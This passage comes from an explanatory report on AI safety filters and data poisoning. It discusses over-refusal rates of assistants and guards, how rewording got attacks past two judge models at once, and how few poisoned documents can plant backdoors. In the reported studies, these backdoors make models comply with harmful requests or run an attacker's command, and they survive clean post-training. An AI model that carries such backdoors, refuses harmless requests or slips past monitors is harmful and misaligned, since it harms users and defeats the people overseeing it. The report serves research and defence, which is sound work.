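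A model gets credit on the benchmark's main score only if it changes its verdict correctly when the rules change for the same image. Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6 out of 100, GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6. Song and colleagues trained a much smaller model on pairs of cases with the same image but different verdicts, and it scored 72.1. This shows that a frozen model can follow new rules if its training prepared it to read them. But the model's overall accuracy fell from 86% on the kinds of rules it had trained with to 70% on new ones. Human reviewers reached about 90% on both.

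A guard model can also fail when the model it protects is updated. Some guards take as input the main model's embedding of a text, a list of numbers that represents the text, and a new version of the main model may produce different embeddings. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the embeddings of small Qwen models, then disturbed the embeddings without changing the classifier. Its AUC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, no better than guessing. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the wrong classifications had a confidence above 0.8, so a developer who watched only the confidence scores could easily miss the failure.

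Sahoo and colleagues simulated the changes rather than comparing successive versions of a model, so this is weaker evidence about real updates than it first appears. They describe the critical disturbance as a turn of about one degree, but their formula adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates, which turns a typical embedding by about 31 degrees. They also report a collapse when every embedding shifts by the same small amount in the same direction. This result is hard to explain, because such a shift should change all scores almost equally, like a new threshold, and leave the AUC nearly intact. Their advice to retrain the classifier and test it on labelled examples after every model update is still sensible.

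*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) proposes an automatic alarm for when a guard's inputs have drifted from those it was calibrated on. It also describes another easily missed failure, in which a guard that reasons before answering can run out of tokens before it produces a valid score.

### Over-refusal and the errors near the boundary

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is the false positive that users of AI assistants notice most. Its rate depends heavily on the requests. In tests from August 2026, Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, used several sets of prompts that look unsafe but are safe. Refusal rates were 0.4% to 2.8% on XSTest and 15.2% to 45.2% on FalseReject. On OR-Bench-Hard, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the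 model refused 6.2%. A developer who looked only at the model's own refusals would miss most of the false positives in that test.

Refusals are much rarer on ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) asked four models open-ended medical questions in nine languages and collected 3,600 answers from each. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the questions, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Most of GPT-4o's refusals were in Zulu, where it refused 2% of questions, and Swahili, where it refused 1.5%.

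Biology is at the other extreme. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of trials with benign biology prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. Both also refused every trial with the benchmark's other prompts. Sonnet therefore separated benign prompts from the rest to some extent, but its threshold was very strict. The benign set contains only 12 prompts, each tried five times, so the percentages are rough. Wording greatly affected some models' refusal rates. Amazon's Nova Pro, for example, refused 0.6% of all prompts in their standard form and 86.7% under one alternative framing.

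Errors concentrated near the decision boundary would explain these differences. In the geometric example with a 36-degree tilt, the filter misclassifies about half of the inputs exactly on its boundary, 8% of those one standard deviation away, and 0.3% of those two standard deviations away. Most everyday questions are far from the boundary, while safe test prompts designed to look unsafe are close to it.

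Developers can unintentionally move more outputs close to a filter's threshold, where the filter is least reliable. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, consider the common practice of training a model to produce outputs that the developer's filter will not block. The model can meet this goal with outputs that score just below the threshold. Some of those outputs will be harmful and still pass, while a small scoring error will be enough to block the harmless ones.

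Ball and Haupt give a short proof that the system as a whole is least useful at the threshold. They assume that blocking becomes more useful as the harm score rises, that passing becomes less useful, and that the developer has set the threshold where the two are equally useful. A score on either side of the threshold therefore makes one of the choices more useful than it is at the threshold.

Their method, Boundary Guidance, therefore rewards a model for outputs that the filter can classify confidently. If u is a measure of helpfulness and t is the filter's harm score, from 0 to 1 with a threshold of 0.5, the reward is

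R = u + |t − 0.5|

They trained four models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights on 7,880 prompts and had GPT-4.1 rate the results after filtering. Average harmfulness fell for all four, for example from 0.19 to 0.04 for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Helpfulness rose significantly for two of the models and did not change significantly for the other two.

The method has two limits as a fix for locked-in errors. It changes the weights of the model that writes the outputs, so it produces a new version and does not repair the old one. It also leaves the filter's boundary where it was. Outputs that the filter scores as clearly unsafe get the same reward as those it scores as clearly safe, on the assumption that the filter will block the unsafe ones. If the filter is confidently wrong about some kind of harm, moving outputs away from its threshold will not help.

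### Flaws that produce only one kind of error

A flaw in the training data can raise one error rate without raising the other. Labels that are uniformly too strict mostly add false positives. A gap in the data can mostly add false negatives. If a guard model's training data contained no examples of a new type of fraud, the guard may pass every case of it without blocking any additional good messages. Developers might also learn of one error much sooner than the other, since users complain about wrong refusals, but a harmful output that passes may give nobody a reason to report it.

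A backdoor is a trained-in behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, and it can leave ordinary error rates unchanged. Suppose someone has trained a guard to pass any text that contains a rare trigger. Ordinary test inputs don't contain the trigger, so the guard blocks and passes the same ones as a clean guard would. Its boundary is in the right place almost everywhere, except in a small region that only the attacker knows about. Measuring false positives and misses on normal traffic will not reveal the backdoor.

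### Whether a second filter solves the problem

An obvious response to all this is to add another filter. If one filter misses 10% of bad inputs and a second one also misses 10%, they should together miss only 1%. That calculation assumes that their errors are independent. For two filters with the same miss rate m, and a correlation r between their misses, the share of bad inputs that gets past both is

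m² + r × m(1 − m)

With r = 0 this gives m², as hoped. With r = 1 it gives m, and the second filter adds nothing.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often filters that check an AI agent's actions before they take effect miss the same bad actions. The test included 560 actions that a filter should block. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors were independent, 1.1% would have got past both, but 5.2% did, a correlation of about 0.43. A judge combined with a set of 174 fixed rules did much better. The rules alone missed 13.4% and the judge alone missed 10.5%, but together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

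Yang converts such results into the number of independent filters that would perform equally well. Two judges performed like 1.2 to 1.6 independent filters, depending on the pair and how one counts actions that a judge refers to a human. A judge and the rules together performed like 1.8 to 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies helped little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites Kohli's similar finding that a panel of nine leading models provides only about two votes' worth of independent information. As with one model's self-consistent errors, comparing answers does not expose a mistake that all the judges share.

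The causes of these shared errors are uncertain. Similar training data could give several judges the same misplaced boundary, but some actions may be hard for any judge to classify. Yang estimates that difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on the method, and concludes that his data are not enough to settle the question.

Even an independent filter helps less if it misses many bad actions. The rules missed 53% of 87 bad actions from areas they weren't written for, such as cloud services and databases. A filter that misses half of the bad actions lets through about half of what its partner misses. Improving one filter may not help the combination. Yang added a package of rules that cut the rules' miss rate by a fifth, but the package caught none of the bad actions that any group of three judges had missed.

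Yang's test did not include anyone trying to defeat both filters, and a deliberate attacker makes matters worse. Ray took 34 attack goals that one judge had flagged and tried 12 ways of rewording them. For 41% of the goals, a single rewording got past two judges at once. The sample was small and selected, so the result shows that two judges can share a weakness but not how often they do.

A second filter also doesn't reduce false positives if either filter can block an input on its own, because the second may block good inputs that the first would pass. Two independent filters that each block 9% of good inputs will together block about 17%. The developer can instead require both filters to agree before blocking, but then a bad input passes if either one misses it. Either way, combining filters reduces one kind of error and increases the other, much as moving a threshold does. The combination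 improves on a single filter only to the extent that the second filter uses information or makes distinctions that the first doesn't.

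## Kinds of data poisoning and how much data each needs

Most of the data flaws described so far were accidents. In data poisoning, someone deliberately adds or alters training data to change what the trained model does. An attacker can choose examples for their effect and disguise them, so a much smaller amount of bad data may be enough. The amount needed depends on what the attacker wants the model to do.

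### Poisoned training data and attacks on a finished model

Attacks on AI systems differ in what the attacker controls. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) currently uses. An attacker who controls some of the training data can poison it. An attacker who can change the weights directly can carry out model poisoning, in the taxonomy's terms, for example by publishing a doctored copy of a popular model. Other attackers leave the weights unchanged and send a finished model misleading queries, or plant instructions in a document that the model will read during use.

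An attacker can use the same web page for prompt injection and data poisoning. If a chatbot reads planted instructions on the page while answering a question, they can spoil that answer, but the attack ends once the page is no longer in the input. The page can cause error lock-in only if a developer collects it as training data, because its content can then influence the weights.

### Four aims of data poisoning

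The NIST taxonomy sorts data poisoning by aim. Availability poisoning degrades the model as a whole. Targeted poisoning makes it wrong about chosen inputs, such as a specific program that a malware detector should block. Backdoor poisoning makes it misbehave only when the input contains a trigger.

A gradual shift in a model's beliefs or opinions has no category of its own. In the AI policy newsletter The Substrate, Banerjee lists "systematic ideological bias" alongside backdoors as a form of model subversion. Such a shift resembles targeted poisoning of a whole topic, but each planted document may contain only an opinion or a slanted choice of facts, so a search for false statements would not find it.

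| Aim | NIST term | Who encounters the error | Whether ordinary tests reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General degradation | Availability poisoning | Everyone | Usually, because overall accuracy falls |
| Targeted error | Targeted poisoning | Anyone who sends one of the chosen inputs | Only if the tests include those inputs |
| Backdoor | Backdoor poisoning | Only people whose input contains the trigger | Rarely, because the tests lack the trigger |
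| Shift of belief or opinion | None | Anyone who asks about the topic | Only if the tests cover the topic |

General degradation changes a model's outputs for most kinds of input. Targeted errors and shifts of belief change its answers to a particular group of questions, for every user who asks them. A backdoor changes the model's outputs only when the trigger appears.

The amount of data an attacker needs also depends on the aim. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker who mislabels training examples to degrade the whole model may need to mislabel a large percentage of the dataset. Changing the results for one group of inputs takes only a small number of examples, proportional to the size of the group. They call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against.

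### From spam filters to web-scale datasets

The earliest known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. Nelson and colleagues (2008) showed how to poison a spam filter so that it blocked legitimate mail. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the filter learned from spam messages that Nelson's team had created to include many words from ordinary correspondence.

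Suppose a spam filter counts words, and "meeting" appears in 100 legitimate messages and 10 spam messages in its training data. The filter treats the word as a sign of legitimate mail. If an attacker adds 200 poisoned messages that contain it, the word appears in 210 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones, so the filter treats it as a sign of spam. The filter then marks more legitimate messages as spam for everyone who relies on it. The attacker doesn't have to falsify any labels, because the poisoned messages really are spam.

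Nelson and colleagues also proposed a defence that tests each new training example and leaves it out if accuracy falls. This suits a small filter and an attack that lowers accuracy. It would take far too much computation for a language model with millions of training documents, and it would miss a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged.

Language models learn largely from web pages, many of which anyone can edit. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) argues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical pretraining dataset, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025).

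Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and the content at an address can change after the publisher has compiled the list, for instance when a domain gets a new owner. Publishers can include a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, of each item so that anyone who downloads the data can reject items that have changed. A hash doesn't protect against a page that was already poisoned when the publisher computed the hash.

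Carlini and colleagues did not settle how much poisoned data an attacker would need. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attack requires a fixed percentage of the training data, such as the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues used in 2024. If that were true, larger models would be safer, because they train on more data and the attacker would have to plant more documents.

### The same 250 documents at every model size

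Souly and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found to make efficient use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data. For each of these eight combinations of model size and dataset, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and trained three models at each dose from different random starting points.

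The planted behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger, was fairly harmless. The researchers chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, without any further training. They measured perplexity, which is low for text that a language model assigns a high probability and high for random tokens. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

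The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The models acquired the backdoor at similar points in training, after a similar number of poisoned documents, even though the largest had by then processed more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, or 1,680 each on average. For comparison, the table shows how many documents of that length would make up 0.1% of the data.

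| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

For the largest model, 250 documents are about one six-hundredth of what the older assumption implied.

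In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from its halfway point and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. In a related run, the poisoned model's accuracy on eight standard benchmarks was within one percentage point of the clean model's, so those benchmarks would not have exposed the attack.

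### Why the number matters more than the percentage

The earlier loss calculation, in which a model repeats an error as often as its sources do, suggests an explanation, although the experiments did not test it. If k poisoned documents and c clean ones contain the same kind of input, the poisoned share is

q = k / (k + c)

Triggers are usually very rare in clean text, so c is close to zero and q is close to 1. Adding a billion clean documents that lack the trigger doesn't dilute the poison. The attacker needs only enough examples for the model to learn the pattern, which took somewhere between 100 and 250 in the pretraining experiments.

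However, a trigger does not have to be rare. Souly and colleagues point out that it could be a feature of writing style shared by members of one social group, who would then set off the backdoor in ordinary use without knowing it. By the same formula, such an attack should need more poisoned data, because clean documents in that style would contradict the poisoned ones.

Because the number of poisoned documents needed stays fixed as datasets grow, the attacker gets more places to plant them without more work, and the defender has to find them among more clean documents. If every document in the 13-billion-weight model's dataset were as long as the average poisoned one, the dataset would hold about 155 million documents, and 250 poisoned ones would be one in 620,000. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of clean documents would flag about 1.5 million of them, along with at most 250 poisoned ones.

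Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights would need 11 trillion tokens of training data. 250 documents would make up about one part in 26 million of that data. These experiments don't show whether 250 would still be enough, because the largest model Souly and colleagues trained was 40 times smaller.

The calculation also applies to accidents such as "vegetative electron microscopy", since the few documents that contained the phrase had little competition.

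### Fine-tuning, further clean training and the study's limits

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a developer further trains an existing model on a smaller set of examples. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success rate when the number of poisoned examples stayed the same. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to give GPT-3.5 Turbo the backdoor that makes a model switch to German. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the attack success rate to pass 80%, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

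They fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results, where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

For a fixed success rate, the formula requires only about five more poisoned examples when the dataset grows 100 times larger, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The formula is more reliable for the trend than for exact numbers. It predicts an 80% success rate at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, well below the measured range, perhaps because the published constants are rounded. The researchers also warn that other equations could fit the same data.

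One of the poisoned Llama models complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those that didn't. In a sample from XSTest, it also refused 39% of the harmless prompts that sound alarming, up from 6% before fine-tuning. Most of that increase came from the fine-tuning itself, since a model fine-tuned without poison refused 29%. A developer who tested the poisoned model without the trigger might conclude that it was too strict and never suspect that it would comply with harmful requests.

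Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In the Pythia experiments, at least 1,700 more steps of clean pretraining slowly reduced the success rate, by amounts that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the data. When the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, about 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked much faster. Training the poisoned GPT-3.5 models on 100 examples of answering German questions in English was enough to push the success rate below 30%. In Pythia, similar training almost eliminated the backdoor.

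That last result favours the defender, because the researchers knew which behaviour to train against. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, from planted document to released product, or establish whether pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training. They also tested only a narrow set of behaviours. Making an agent take a specific harmful action in a specific situation might need more examples than making a model produce gibberish.

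### Medical misinformation without a trigger

A planted falsehood can work without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular dataset for training language models, by replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where some of the researchers work, this significantly increased the risk of medical harm from the resulting models.

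Anyone who asks such a model about an affected subject may get a harmful answer, so the error reaches many more people than a typical backdoor does. It should also be easier to find, because an ordinary medical question can expose it, but a tester still has to ask about the right subject and know the correct answer.

In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, 0.001% is 2.6 million tokens, or about 1,500 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. This is several times their 250, but the comparison is rough because the models, datasets and measures of success differ.

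The poison's share of the whole dataset is also a misleading guide to how difficult such an attack is, because the poison competes only with other text on the same topic. If accurate material on a treatment makes up 0.01% of the tokens, replacing a tenth of it takes 0.001% of the dataset. If an attacker instead adds 250 false documents, they make up 2.4% of the documents on that topic when there are already 10,000 accurate ones, and 83% when there are only 50.

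For this reason, the finding that a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough may not apply to attacks that shift a model's beliefs. A larger dataset usually contains a larger amount of accurate text about vaccines, for example, so an attacker would have to add more false text to keep up. An attacker would need less false text for rare diseases, local politics and little-known people. Models already make more mistakes on these subjects, so planted errors could look like ordinary ones.

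Alber and colleagues also proposed a defence that compares a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, a report on the technology site Hackster, says this check could catch about nine-tenths of harmful content. The check screens the model's outputs and does not remove the falsehood from its weights.

### Poison in post-training data

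Post-training uses much smaller datasets than pretraining, and developers often obtain them from contractors, users or public collections. Its stages include supervised fine-tuning on example answers and preference training on pairs of answers in which a rater has marked the better one. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when poisoned data enters at more than one stage.

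The experiments used Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. The fine-tuning data included 4,500 examples of refusals. Poisoning 90 of these (2%) made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Clean preference training then reduced this rate to nearly zero, so a developer who tested the model afterwards would probably conclude that the backdoor was gone.

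Poisoning the preference data as well changed the outcome. In the smallest model, poisoning about 22 of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs brought the success rate close to 100%. Without the poisoned refusals, this took 2% of the preference pairs. Sanderson and colleagues also tried a method in which a separate reward model learns from the preference pairs to score answers, and the main model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. With this method, neither poisoning 5% of the pairs nor poisoning the refusals had a meaningful effect alone, but doing both produced a working backdoor.

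Sanderson and colleagues call the misleading result of testing each stage separately the "single-attacker illusion". These combined results come from a scenario in which one attacker uses the same trigger in both datasets. An attacker with access to only one dataset would have a harder task. Even so, a developer cannot assume that the next stage will remove a small amount of poison unless that stage's data are clean.

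Many developers also select training examples for quality, which could remove poison before training. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that this helps against openly harmful examples, which often receive low scores. Harmless-looking examples that weaken a model's safety training were much harder to separate from good data. In one test, selection increased the harmful share of the data because it discarded a larger proportion of the good examples than of the bad ones.

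Li and colleagues then designed poisoned examples to pass data selection. When the selector discarded 90% of the data, it kept more than 90% of the examples they had made from harmful material. Models trained on the selected data scored between 3.30 and 4.01 on a 1-to-5 harmfulness scale, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

Selection can therefore increase the poisoned share of the data. If 100 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, and the selector keeps 1,000, including 90 of the poisoned ones, that share rises from 1% to 9%. This is close to a worst case, because the researchers could consult the target model and the selector while preparing the examples. But the attack also worked on other models, and the examples tended to pass other selection methods.

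### Poisoned models and datasets from suppliers

An organisation that downloads a fine-tuned model also depends on data it may never see. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, imagined a security team that adopts such a model to sort alerts about suspicious activity. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B on synthetic alerts, 85% of which were benign. A poisoned version of the data also contained malicious alerts from one user, labelled "benign".

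| Fine-tuning | Accuracy on ordinary alerts: Llama | Accuracy on ordinary alerts: Qwen | Chosen user's malicious alerts passed: Llama | Chosen user's malicious alerts passed: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 17.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Clean data | 96% | 86% | 20% | 71% |
| Poisoned data | 82.7% | 82.7% | 100% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that a model can perform much better than its untuned version and still have a complete blind spot for one user. But the figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the untuned Qwen model called every alert malicious and the poisoned models called every alert benign. In that case, the untuned and poisoned models' accuracies would add up to exactly 100%, as they do here. The paper does not report how many malicious alerts from other users the poisoned models caught, so the blind spot may have covered every user.

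Either way, overall accuracy was a poor guide. A model that calls every alert benign would score about 85% on data like these but be useless for security. Measuring false positives and misses separately would expose that failure, but not a blind spot for a single user. The clean Qwen model's 71% miss rate for that user also shows that a model can be dangerously wrong without any poisoning.

Microsoft drew attention to such supply chains in November 2026. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's computer. A coding agent makes this possible because it can act on its outputs, so the harm from a planted error is not limited to a bad answer.

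Two days earlier, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) had described a way to turn a capable agent model into a "sleeper agent" by editing fewer than ten neurons. Advanced AI agents could detect the edits. Editing neurons this way is model poisoning, since the attacker changes the weights without touching the training data. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) describes a similar, older demonstration, in which the makers of PoisonGPT edited an open model to spread misinformation and put it on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, to show how people might unknowingly adopt it.

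The distinction affects detection. A developer who has the original copy of an edited model can compare the two to see which weights changed, but there is usually no clean version of a model trained on poisoned data to compare it with.

### Documented incidents and the sceptics' case

All the poisoned language models described above came from researchers. Documented attacks on real products are few, and most are old. Vassilev and colleagues list three:

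- In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to misbehave in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down.
- At around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter so that it would let other malicious messages through.
- Attackers submitted altered samples of a ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform, which led VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to misclassify the family.

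In each case, the attackers relied on a system that kept learning from new data after release. A frozen model cannot be attacked this way. None of the three incidents shows that anyone has successfully poisoned the pretraining data of a major language model.

News reports can make data poisoning seem more common than the evidence suggests, because "poisoned" has a broader meaning in computer security. For example, Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reported that two releases of a Microsoft software package for building AI agents contained code that stole login credentials. The attack altered software, not training data, so the remedy was a clean copy of the package and no model had to be retrained.

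Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning attacks difficult to mount in practice because the attacker needs control over part of the training process. Someone who plants documents on the web cannot be sure that a developer will collect them, that they will pass the filters or that later training will preserve their effect, and may have to wait months to find out. Malicious software and misleading inputs work faster, so a criminal has little reason to choose poisoning, though a government or a determined insider might be more patient.

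The shortage of known cases is only weak evidence about backdoors, however, because backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes. Banerjee suggests that the public may know of few sabotage operations because of survivorship bias, since the most successful ones would stay secret and victims are reluctant to disclose them. If outsiders had a one-in-ten chance of discovering each backdoor, there would still be a 59% chance that they had discovered none after five successful attacks.

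The same explanation is much less convincing for general degradation, because developers routinely measure accuracy and would probably notice a large drop. Planted misinformation is an intermediate case, because users could encounter it every day but might mistake it for an ordinary language model error.

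## Whether flaws survive the rest of training

A flaw from pretraining becomes a locked-in error only if it is still in the weights at release. Before then, the developer trains the model further with supervised fine-tuning, preference training and often reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program or a rater scores the attempts. Part of this post-training aims to remove bad behaviour. If it reliably removed the flaws left from pretraining, the second premise would be false for most of the flaws described so far, whether planted or accidental.

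### Why later training can miss a flaw

A training step moves the weights θ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss L on an example x. With step size η,

new θ = θ − η ∇L(x)

where the gradient ∇L(x) records how the loss responds to a small change in each weight. Let s be the log-probability of some unwanted output in the situation that brings it out. For small steps, s changes by about

Δs ≈ −η ∇s · ∇L(x)

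If the unwanted output and the training example depend on different weights, the product ∇s · ∇L(x) is close to zero and the training step barely changes the flaw. If the example shows the same situation with a better answer, the product is positive and the unwanted output becomes less likely. The product can also be negative, and then training on a clean example strengthens the flaw.

A training step adjusts the outputs that occur in training and changes other behaviours, including bad ones, only as a side effect. Preference training compares two answers already in the dataset. Reinforcement learning scores answers the model has just produced, so if the model misbehaves only when an input contains a trigger, and no training task contains that trigger, the misbehaviour never occurs in training and is never penalised. Both methods usually also penalise the model for drifting far from where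 it started, which protects useful abilities but can also protect flaws.

Side effects can still be large, because a neural network uses the same weights for many purposes. Researchers therefore need experiments to find out whether a particular flaw survives.

### Two early results on planted behaviour

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned language models to have backdoors and then gave them clean safety training, which did not remove the backdoors. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues point out that this poisoning took place entirely after pretraining and used large amounts of malicious data, and that it is unclear whether a real attacker would have such access. The experiment therefore does not show that poisoned web pages could create a backdoor.

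Zhang and colleagues therefore started with the web data. They pretrained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They planted one of four behaviours in each poisoned model, then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean conversations.

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after clean post-training |
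|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which can leak private instructions | Yes | Persisted, more strongly in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |
| Favouring a chosen product or a false answer in comparisons | No | Persisted |

The false answers and product preferences are the closest to an ordinary locked-in error, because they need no trigger. Zhang and colleagues planted 50 product preferences and 50 factual mistakes, and the poisoned models leaned towards both kinds of planted answer on questions that were not in the poisoned data. The gibberish backdoor was the most robust, surviving even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. Without the trigger, the models' outputs were as coherent as those of clean models.

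Going by the formula, the harmful-request backdoor may have failed partly because safety training consists largely of harmful requests paired with good answers, which directly contradict the planted behaviour. Few clean conversations, by contrast, have any bearing on whether a model produces gibberish after a trigger. The trigger still often made the models produce incoherent text when it followed a harmful request. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to learn the planted behaviour properly. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about whether safety training would remove it from a more capable model.

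### A backdoor that survived three clean stages

A planted behaviour can do more harm in an AI agent than in a chatbot because the agent can act on it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent issue an attacker's command on the user's computer. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% poison. They then trained the models to be command-line agents on clean data, using about 150,000 supervised fine-tuning examples, 9,369 preference pairs and 200 reinforcement-learning tasks.

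The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was ordinary text that a user's own request might contain. They tested each on about 1,000 new requests, with 32 tries per request. The table gives the averages for the largest model over three training runs.

| After | Ordinary trigger: at least one success in 32 tries | Ordinary trigger: single try | Rare trigger: at least one success in 32 tries | Rare trigger: single try |
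|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 48.7% | 13.1% | 2.2% |
| Preference training | 91.3% | 48.3% | 13.8% | 2.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline figure of 92.7% is the share of requests for which the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries. Hu and colleagues prefer this measure because a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times, across many users, and the attacker needs only one success. The single-try rate of 50.9% is a better estimate of the risk to someone who sends one request.

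The two measures together also show that the failures were systematic. With the rare trigger, the agent produced the command in 1.8% of tries. If that risk had been the same for every request, the agent would have produced the command at least once for roughly 40% of requests, but it did so for only 10.5%. The failures were therefore concentrated in a minority of requests, where the agent produced the command in about one try in six.

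After pretraining, the ordinary trigger's success rate varied from 1.3% to 85.0% between runs because the models had not yet learned the chat format used in the tests. Clean supervised fine-tuning taught them the format and so brought out the backdoor. A developer who tested the pretrained model and found little might wrongly conclude that the data were clean.

Preference training and reinforcement learning then changed almost nothing. The reinforcement-learning stage involved roughly 32,000 attempts (200 tasks, 16 attempts each, ten passes). On similar tasks without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the planted command in 0.0% of outputs, so this stage had essentially no instances of it to penalize.

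Poisoned documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact were far more effective than poisoned sample conversations in which an assistant carried out the command. With the ordinary trigger, the 4-billion-weight model's final rates were 92.7% for the documents and 3.2% for the conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that clean conversations overwrite a pattern of response without correcting a false belief on which the model can later act.

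Standard tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. At the end of training, the poisoned models chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model, and got the whole command right 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9%.

The dose was large, however. At about 200 tokens per document, 0.1% of the data is about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the 250 that were enough for the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues. Hu and colleagues tried smaller doses only with the rare trigger and only in single runs. With 2,500 documents, the finished agent produced the command at least once for 1.4% of requests with the trigger and for none without it. With about 50,000 documents, the figure was 0.8%. More poison should not work less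 well, so differences this small are probably noise. These runs do not show how well the ordinary trigger would work at a small dose.

### What further training removes

Developers could rely on further training to weaken every flaw if models simply forgot old material as they learned new material. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) measured such forgetting for text that a model can reproduce word for word. They compared Comma, a 7-billion-weight model, with a version trained on 30 billion more tokens, two thirds from a Danish collection and one third from Comma's original data.

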